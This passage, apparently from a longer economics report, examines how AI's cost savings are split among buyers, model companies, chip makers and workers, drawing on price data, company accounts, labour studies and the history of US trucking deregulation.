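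Under Jackson and Kanik's test, buyers gain if AI's productivity rises faster than the seller's markup, which is its price divided by its unit cost. Suppose AI becomes twice as productive, so its unit cost falls from $1 to 50 cents. If the markup rises from 1.2 to 1.5, the price falls from $1.20 to 75 cents. If the markup doubles to 2.4, the price stays at $1.20 and the seller keeps all the savings. Jackson and Kanik prove that in their model the markup always rises more slowly than productivity, as long as businesses still use both workers and AI for the same tasks. The seller therefore passes on some of every improvement, though they give no general figure for how much.

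In the same model, a price cap at the competitive level, or a tax that takes all of the monopolist's profit, restores the output of a competitive market. Nicastro's argument is a reason for caution. A company considering a $1 billion project with a 10 percent chance of success needs to expect more than $10 billion if it works, and a cap that removes that payoff may prevent the project. Jackson and Kanik leave this question to later research.

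Cheaper computing may not help companies that adapt a supplier's AI model with their own data and sell the result. In the theoretical model from *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), when computing for that adaptation is expensive and then gets cheaper, the supplier may raise the price of running the AI model, and the companies' profits can fall.

### Model prices are falling, but buyers' bills may not be

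The first evidence that model sellers compete is their falling prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI followed the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent.

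The cost of achieving a given score falls 66 percent a quarter just after a model first reaches it and 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology remove it. If so, the extra profit on a new model lasts much less time than the typical innovator's did in Nordhaus's data.

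But falling prices alone do not prove that sellers are competing. A monopolist also cuts its price when its costs fall, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how fast their costs have fallen. A reader, Nils Lehr, writes in a comment under the article that AI companies have been selling at a loss with investors' money, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy that will end.

What customers pay may also change differently from the price of reaching a given test score. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and matched them with test results. The price of a given model fell only about 10 percent a year. Adjusted for quality, prices across the market fell about 52 percent a year, far less than Epoch AI's 13-fold decline. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI tracks whichever model is cheapest, and most customers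 don't switch that quickly. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models "reason" at length before they answer. If the price per word halves and the model generates twice as many words, the customer pays the same.

That last result covers a short period, and Zhu's index is sensitive to the choice of tests. Leaving out tests that models may have seen in training changes the estimated rate of decline by two-thirds. A business may also be getting better work for the same price. But if it pays as much per task as last year, it has no new saving to pass on to its customers.

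Cheap alternatives limit what the leading sellers can charge for older abilities. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough to run on a consumer's own computer trail the best models by a year or less. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat to the leading companies is smaller than it looks, because their own models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Revenue so far supports Tabarrok. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, China's six leading AI firms, several of which give their models away, earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

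### Losses at a model company, profits at a chip company

Anthropic's accounts are rare evidence of a leading AI seller's margins. In the third quarter of 2026, it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company had made an operating profit in the previous quarter, and it blamed the operating loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but that was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes.

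An operating loss of about 3 percent of revenue could mean that competition keeps prices close to costs, or that a company earns high margins on its current model and spends them all on building the next one. A published total for operating costs isn't enough to tell which. In the first case, customers already get most of the benefit. In the second, they may be paying well above the cost of what they use, and prices might not fall when spending on new models slows.

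The loss is better evidence about Anthropic's suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, or almost 59% of its revenue. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) puts its future computing bill at $895 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic also agreed to costly short-term contracts in a hurry, which suggests that it had a weak bargaining position.

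Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train and run AI models, is on the other side of that market. It earned $65.3 billion on quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is 56 cents of profit per dollar of sales, after research and tax. Profits can include investment gains, so the margin on chips may be somewhat lower, but no plausible correction would bring it down to the level expected in a market that is easy to enter.

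Nvidia's margin could come from a shortage or from a lack of rivals. In a shortage, buyers bid up the price of the available chips, and the margin falls when factories catch up. Canadian truckers similarly kept more than half of their cost reductions in the late 1990s because their trucks were full. But Nvidia doubled its revenue in a year and still kept 56 percent. That suggests buyers have few good substitutes, though demand also grew enormously, and a year or two of weaker demand would be a better test.

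Nvidia has powerful suppliers of its own. Epoch AI finds that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI chips need, rose from 52 percent of the chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63 percent. Chips now use more memory, so the increase doesn't prove that memory makers have raised their margins. But the few companies that make this memory could also collect part of the saving.

For every $100 that customers pay Anthropic, it spends about $59 on computing. Epoch AI estimates that servers make up 60 percent of the cost of owning a large AI data centre, which would be about $35 of the $59. If all of that went to Nvidia, and Nvidia made its usual profit on it, Nvidia's profit would be roughly $20 of the original $100. The real figure is lower, because Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon, and other companies supply parts of each server.

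Nvidia's profits are harder to compare with the gains from AI, because nobody has a good measure of those gains. Nordhaus found that innovators have usually kept 7 percent of the gains at first. Four quarters like the last one would bring Nvidia $261 billion in profit. For that to be 7 percent of the year's gains, AI would have to be worth about $3.7 trillion a year, or roughly 3 percent of world output. Counting other firms' profits would raise that figure. AI may reach that value, and Nvidia's customers are paying now for chips that they will use for several years. But either the gains are already very large, or chip sellers are keeping a much larger share of them than Nordhaus's average, or buyers have overestimated what the chips will earn.

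### What truckload carriers can and cannot show

The trucking record supports the first prediction for firms that use AI in businesses that are easy to enter. In truckload freight, shippers got nearly all of the carriers' savings. Bookkeeping services and translation agencies are similar businesses today, because a newcomer needs little capital and can buy the same AI as everyone else. An established firm that tries to keep the savings will therefore lose customers to one that doesn't. Freight brokers are an early test, though their profits had not collapsed by autumn 2026.

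AI might make other industries easier to enter too, because a small firm could do work that used to need a large staff. Athey and Scott Morton point out that it could also make entry harder. If using AI well requires a large fixed cost for access fees or adapting the software, fewer firms will be able to afford it. Less-than-truckload trucking, where newcomers need terminals, became more concentrated after 1980, although shippers still got most of the saving.

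Trucking cannot test the second prediction, because after 1980 no carrier had to buy a key input from a few powerful sellers. Several manufacturers sold trucks, diesel had a market price, and none of these suppliers could charge a carrier more when it saved money, for example by driving fewer miles per load after reform. An AI supplier, by contrast, can base its fee on how much the AI saves the buyer.

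Before 1980, the Teamsters union was trucking's closest equivalent to an AI supplier. Its members lost much of their extra pay once new carriers could hire non-union drivers. An AI supplier would be vulnerable in the same way if its customers' new competitors could use another supplier. But the Teamsters depended on the Interstate Commerce Commission to keep new carriers out. Nvidia doesn't need regulation to protect it in this way, because its rivals have to match its chips.

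If demand follows a straight line, a monopoly chip maker passes on half of a fall in its costs. Three equal model companies then pass on three-quarters of what they receive, and fiercely competitive businesses that use AI pass on everything, so customers receive 37.5 percent of the original saving. Truckload trucking had only the last stage, so shippers received nearly all of the saving. The AI figure is an illustration, since nobody knows the shape of demand for AI, but it shows that competition among the businesses that use AI cannot make up for a lack of competition among their suppliers.

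Sellers had market power in two parts of the freight record, trucking under operating certificates and rail service to captive shippers, and the rail case is the closer parallel to AI. Certificates were scarce because the ICC limited them, and they lost almost all their value within a few years of a change in policy. They would be a good model for AI only if governments limited who could sell it, for instance through strict licensing. Chips are scarce because they are hard to make. A buyer that needs them is more like a power plant served by a single railroad. The plant pays a markup on every ton until a second line is built, and building a rail line, like building a competitive chip, takes money and years.

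The parallel is weaker for the companies that sell models. A power plant cannot move, but many businesses can switch AI models with modest changes to their software, so a customer of Anthropic is more like a shipper with two or three railroads nearby. That position could get worse, because model companies have heavy fixed costs and large commitments, and if some fail, customers will have fewer sellers to choose from.

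## Will workers share in AI's savings?

A firm's savings from AI, after it pays its AI supplier, can go to customers, owners or workers. Economists make three main predictions about the workers' share. People whose skills complement AI may earn more, because the technology makes each hour of their work more valuable. Employers may keep most of the gain as profit. Or firms may first automate the jobs that pay a premium, so that part of what employers save is pay that workers lose. The trucking record is most useful for judging this last prediction. Evidence on the other two comes mostly from the first few years of AI itself.

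### Workers whose skills complement AI

Suppose software that marks suspicious spots on a scan lets a radiologist read 70 scans a day instead of 50. If cheaper readings double the number of scans that hospitals order, hospitals will compete for radiologists, whose pay will rise. If hospitals order no more scans, they will need two-sevenths fewer radiologists.

Johnston and Makridis looked for such effects in *AI, Output, and Employment* (2026), using records covering nearly all US employers from 2017 to 2024. They scored how far AI could do or help with each occupation's tasks, and used those scores to rate the exposure of every industry in every state, based on the jobs it had before the pandemic. The Texas oil industry, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers from Oklahoma's, so their scores can differ. They compared how more and less exposed industries had grown,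 controlling for anything that affected a whole state or national industry in a given year.

Output was 7 percent higher for each standard deviation of exposure to AI. An industry one standard deviation above the average is more exposed than about five in six others. Employment rose 4 percent where AI probably needs a person to work with it. Where AI can do a task alone, employment did not change measurably and total wages fell slightly, according to Makridis and Johnston in an article about the study. Their example of work that still needs people is radiology, where software now flags anomalies in scans but doctors make the diagnosis. US hospitals offered a record 1,451 radiology training posts in 2025.

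The same article reports that, by 2023 and 2024, each standard deviation of exposure had raised hourly pay by about 1 percent. College graduates gained 1.4 percent and other workers 0.46 percent. Part of the gain came from people moving into better-paid occupations. Employment rose with exposure only in states where workers had often changed jobs before the pandemic.

*Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) links individual workers' tax records to a Census Bureau survey that asks firms about their use of AI. At firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022, pay in the tenth of occupations most exposed to AI grew 2 to 3 percent more than colleagues' pay. But where the firm was shrinking, exposed workers fell behind by roughly 5.5 to 7 percent within two years. The pay data end in 2023, so they mostly predate the spread of chatbots at work.

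In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of people up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. Young workers were the main exception. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

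This can be true even if exposed industries are hiring overall, because a growing industry can hire more experienced staff and fewer beginners. Young people who did find work got raises, according to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, an essay by one of the two economists who found the 7 percent rise in output. But average pay can also rise because firms become choosier. A firm that used to hire ten graduates, six at $60,000 and four at $70,000, might now hire only the four at $70,000. Its average starting salary would rise from $64,000 to $70,000 without anyone getting a raise.

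AI may not be the whole reason for the gap. The essay describes a study by Lambert and Schindler in which the apparent effect of AI on early-career hiring largely disappears after accounting for firms' adoption of remote work. According to the essay, however, remote work and AI affect nearly the same desk jobs. Lambert and Schindler measured remote work precisely and AI exposure only roughly, so their method would attribute much of any shared effect to remote work.

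### How much of the gain employers keep

Makridis and Johnston calculate that workers get about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output that AI brings. In their article, they put the rise in output by 2024 at 10 percent, not 7, and the rise in the total wage bill at 4.8 percent. Wages make up about 60 percent of output in these industries, so for every $100 of output before AI, output rose by $10 and wages by $2.88.

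The 29-cent figure depends heavily on the 10 percent rise in output. If output rose by 7 percent, as in the paper's abstract, and the wage bill still rose by 4.8 percent, workers got 41 cents of each extra dollar of output. Either share is well below the 60 cents they would have got if pay had kept pace with output. The article also says that AI lowers labour's share of output by five percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, but its own figures imply a fall of about three points, from 60 to 57 percent.

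Makridis and Johnston describe the other 71 cents as profit, but some of it may have gone to customers. They measure real output, which is adjusted for price changes. Suppose an industry with $100 of revenue produces 10 percent more and cuts its prices by 3 percent, so its revenue rises to $106.70. If its wage bill rises by $2.88, its owners and lenders get the other $3.82 of new revenue, and customers save $3.30 through lower prices. Workers still get 29 cents of each extra dollar of real output, but owners and lenders get 38 cents, not 71. In trucking, customers eventually got nearly all of what carriers saved, so the split in the first few years of AI may not last. Makridis and Johnston leave open whether competition will erode the profits.

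The timing of the output gains also casts doubt on whether AI caused them, because they began in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Makridis and Johnston credit business software such as GitHub Copilot, which writes code, but GitHub did not open Copilot to everyone until mid-2022. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that the jobs most exposed to AI differ from others in how much firms over-hired during the pandemic and how easily people can do them from home. Either difference could have affected output and employment in 2021.

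Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, checked the result against workers' reports of how often they use AI. Output had grown faster since 2020 in industries whose workers used AI more often in 2025 and 2026. Employment had probably grown faster there too, though that estimate was imprecise. The pattern in output disappeared when they used employers' reports for whole national industries. They present the results as descriptive, and the growth came before the measured use, so fast-growing industries may have been quicker to adopt AI.

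### Slower pay growth in exposed jobs

Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, reached a gloomier conclusion in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They measured exposure to AI using Anthropic's published data on what people ask its Claude models to do. An occupation counts as highly exposed if people have used Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. About 5.8 million Americans work in such jobs. Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that, after 2023, real pay in the highly exposed ones was 6.7 percent lower than if it had followed pay elsewhere. The gap was 10.7 percent among the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and not statistically significant among the highest-paid.

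Edlich and Slok found no detectable effect on employment, and they infer that firms are taking the gains from AI by holding down wages instead of cutting jobs. Their evidence that firms are not cutting jobs is weak. Their best estimate is that employment in exposed jobs fell by about 6 percent, almost the same as the fall in relative pay, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of a fifth to a rise of a tenth. They also did not measure profits or prices, so even if workers lost pay, their employers may have passed the savings on to customers, as carriers did.

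Edlich and Slok acknowledge that the period after 2023 was unusual for other reasons, since pay was still adjusting after the pandemic. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports their result alongside two opposing views. Anthropic's head of economics wrote in July that AI had not yet visibly hurt the labour market, and a review of the research found little evidence in most datasets of lower wages across the economy. Both views can be correct even if pay is slipping in a few occupations.

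Fear of losing a job might slow pay growth even without layoffs. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. The average worker put the chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20 percent, although job postings and layoffs in exposed occupations had not changed significantly. Someone who expects to be replaced may not risk asking for a raise. In the Cavounidis model, the same fear raises pay because it keeps young people out of the occupation. Fear may therefore lower pay at first for people already in a job, then raise it later if too few newcomers apply.

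### What the falling labour share reflects

*The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (Axios, 2026) reports that labour's share of US gross domestic income fell from 58 percent in 1980 to 51.4 percent recently, for both technological and structural reasons. An economist writing for Haver Analytics calls a decline in labour's share the surest sign that businesses are adopting AI agents. The economist reasons that if the price of machines falls by 10 percent and firms use about 10 percent more of them per worker, spending on machines stays the same and labour's share does not change. But AI agents can replace people in some occupations almost perfectly, so firms would increase their use of agents by far more than 10 percent, and labour's share would fall.

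Labour's share was already falling long before AI agents existed, and technology explains only part of the decline. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that industrial robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery account for about half of the differences between industries in how far labour's share fell after 1987. Weaker unions and less competition among employers may explain some of the rest.

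Trucking shows how labour's share can fall without new technology or any gain to owners. Suppose wages are $60 of a $100 freight bill. If carriers cut pay by 15 percent and competition forces them to pass on the whole saving, wages fall to $51 and the bill to $91. Labour's share drops from 60 to 56 percent, while carriers' profit stays the same and customers get the whole $9 saving.

Average pay can rise while labour's share of income falls. If output per worker rises 10 percent and labour's share falls from 60 to 57 percent, the average worker earns 4.5 percent more. Labour's national share is therefore weak evidence about who is gaining from AI.

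### Why firms automate jobs that pay a premium

In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo divide the economy's work into tasks that either a person or a machine can do. Workers of the same age, education and background earn the same base wage in ordinary jobs. Some jobs pay more, perhaps because of a union contract, a licensing rule or an employer that pays extra to keep people working hard. Firms automate a task when the machine costs less than the wage they pay, including any extra.

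In the earlier example, the $27-an-hour machine replaces a driver paid $30 an hour. It would not replace a warehouse worker paid $18, even if it could do that job just as well. So even if inventors are equally likely to produce a machine for any task, firms will use the machines mostly on tasks that pay a premium.

When machines take over part of a group's work, its average pay changes by approximately

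(1/λ) × output growth − (1/λ) × δ − ρ × δ

Here δ is the fraction of the group's work that machines take over, and ρ is how much more the automated jobs paid than the group's average job. λ measures how easily businesses can use more of one task in place of another, and Acemoglu and Restrepo set it at 0.5. The formula combines three effects:

- Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises demand for every group's work.
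- The group has fewer tasks left to do, which lowers its base wage.
- Its members lose their better jobs and move to ordinary ones.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation raised US output by 14.4 percent between 1980 and 2016, and that ρ was about 35 percent. By the formula, a group that lost a tenth of its work would gain 28.8 percent from higher output, but lose 20 percent from having fewer tasks and 3.5 percent from losing its better jobs. Its net gain would be about 5 percent. A group that lost a fifth of its work would be about 18 percent worse off. These figures leave out competition between groups for the remaining jobs, which the full model includes.

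To estimate ρ, they compared 500 groups of Americans, defined by education, age, sex, race and birthplace. They calculated how much work each group had lost to machines from how far automation had reduced labour's share in the industries that employed the group and how many of its members did routine tasks there. For each additional 10 percent of its work that a group lost, its average pay fell about 20 percent relative to other groups.

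Pay fell unevenly within each group. Losing a tenth of the work lowered pay by about 16 percent among the group's lowest earners and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. The model predicts this difference because the lowest earners had no premium to lose, so only the fall in the base wage hurt them. Pay at the very top fell by about as much as at the bottom, probably because machines could not yet do some of the best-paid jobs.

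High pay can also compensate for dangerous or unpleasant work, and losing that kind of pay doesn't count as losing a premium. To tell the two apart, Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at how often people quit. Workers rarely leave a job that pays more than they could earn elsewhere, but extra pay that only makes up for unpleasant work gives them no such reason to stay. They found that automation had moved people from jobs with low quit rates to jobs with higher ones. The same test works in trucking, where drivers leave LTL carriers far less often than they leave large truckload carriers. Estimates of the lost premium range from 19 to 45 percent, depending on the measure.

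The November 2025 version of *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* has accepted, gives these estimates for 1980 to 2016:

| Effect of automation | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of the rise in pay inequality between groups | 52% |
| of which, from lost premiums | 10 points, or a fifth |
| Productivity gain from lower costs | 3% |
| Share of that gain offset by lost premiums | 60 to 90% |
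| Net productivity gain | 0.3 to 1.3% |
| Rise in the average real wage, without and with lost premiums | 4.5% and 0.5% |

The range of 60 to 90 percent comes mostly from the size of the wage premium. Suppose a job paid $1.35 before it was automated, for work that pays $1 elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines cut costs by 30 percent, so the employer saves about 40 cents. The worker loses 35 cents, or 86 percent of the saving. If the premium is only 20 percent, the employer saves 36 cents and the worker loses 20 cents, or 56 percent of the saving. If the premium is 50 percent, the worker loses more than the employer saves, and automation makes the economy poorer.

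The 30 percent figure comes from research on industrial robots, and Acemoglu and Restrepo apply it to every kind of automation because they lack figures for the others. AI could be much cheaper than the people it replaces. If it cut the cost of a $1.35 job by 80 percent, the employer would save $1.08. The worker would still lose 35 cents, but that would offset only a third of the saving, so the economy would gain much more than it did from robots.

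### Truckers lost the premium but not the work

Truck drivers' pay after 1980 fits the prediction about lost premiums. Rose and Hirsch found that the union premium shrank, while non-union pay hardly changed at first. Union drivers at less-than-truckload carriers were an exception, keeping much of their premium because rivals needed terminals to compete with those carriers. High pay gives a firm a reason to replace workers, but they can keep that pay if the firm has no practical way to replace them.

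The finding that lost wage premiums offset most of the gain from automation applies less easily to trucking. When a machine replaces a driver, the driver moves to a job where the work is worth less. When a non-union carrier took a Teamster's freight, a person still drove the truck, and the work was worth as much as before. Lower rates also increased freight and created driving jobs. If drivers' pay falls from $30 to $27 an hour and a carrier hires an extra driver who would otherwise earn $18, that driver gains $9 an hour. Most displaced Teamsters probably kept driving, though the surveys that recorded their pay did not track their careers.

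In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, firms hire too few people in jobs that pay a premium because the high wage discourages hiring. A lower premium can therefore improve efficiency if firms respond by hiring more. The model treats premiums as fixed, or at least too rigid to adjust fully, so employers can avoid them only by automating. Teamsters' pay did fall after trucking was deregulated, partly because non-union carriers could compete for the same freight.

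Businesses can use AI to help less experienced people do a job or to do the job itself. An insurer might give beginners an AI assistant so that they can handle claims that used to need ten years' experience. The experienced staff then lose their wage premium, as the Teamsters did, but people still do the work, and the beginners may earn more than before. If the AI settles the claims itself, the experienced staff have to find other work, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's calculation applies.

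### One industry then, many occupations now

Trucking and warehousing had about 1.2 million payroll jobs in 1983, when the US had roughly 100 million workers. Teamsters who left the industry were too few to push down pay in construction or factories. AI could affect office work, programming, customer service and driving within the same few years, so people leaving one occupation may find the others shrinking too.

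When automation hits only one group, its members take jobs from others, which spreads the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that, on average, about a third of the initial fall in a group's base wage remains with the group. By their estimates, if automation took a tenth of one group's work, the initial fall of 20 percent would shrink to about 7 percent. If it took a tenth of every group's work at once, each group would lose about 19 percent, because there would be no unaffected occupations to move into. Higher output would offset some or all of that loss, and the gain in output would be larger if automation were more widespread. A study of a single industry cannot measure either effect, so studies of trucking probably understate what a general wave of automation would do to pay.

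The job market is also different now. Union carriers began closing in a deep recession, when few other employers were hiring. US unemployment was 4.2 percent in July 2026, according to Lichtenberg, which should make it easier to change jobs. People starting their careers are doing less well. SIEPR, a policy research institute at Stanford University, reports that unemployment among new graduates had reached 5.6 percent by early 2026.

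AI might spread faster than non-union trucking did, although so far its use at work has grown unevenly. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, the percentage of American workers using generative AI in their jobs rose sharply in early 2025, then levelled off in the mid-to-high 30s. In the Census survey that Chequer and colleagues used, from a few years earlier, 83 percent of firms already using AI reported no effect on the size of their workforce, 10 percent had expanded it because of AI and 6 percent had cut it. If AI keeps spreading gradually, many jobs can disappear through retirement and reduced hiring. That is easier on people already in work than the bankruptcies that ended so many Teamsters' jobs, but young people bear more of the harm.

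Fewer workers now have a union premium to lose. Just before trucking reform, 56 percent of for-hire drivers belonged to a union, while union contracts today cover about 12 percent of American workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo also find some evidence that automation destroyed more premiums in the early part of the period they study than later, which would be expected if firms automate the most overpaid jobs first. The premiums that remain come more often from professional licences or from employers that choose to pay well. A licence is a little like an ICC certificate, because AI can undercut a lawyer or a pharmacist only as far as the law lets it do their work.

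Workers without a union also have less power to claim a share of the savings. Denmark is a useful comparison because collective agreements cover about 82 percent of its workers. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danes in 11 occupations exposed to AI, matched their answers to official records, and found that using AI chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours. Makridis and Johnston think collective agreements may keep Danish pay from adjusting in either direction. If so, the agreements could be protecting workers from a loss or keeping them from a gain, and the study doesn't show which. These agreements should hold up better than the Teamsters' contract did because they cover most of the workforce. After 1980, any new carrier could hire drivers outside the Teamsters' contract.
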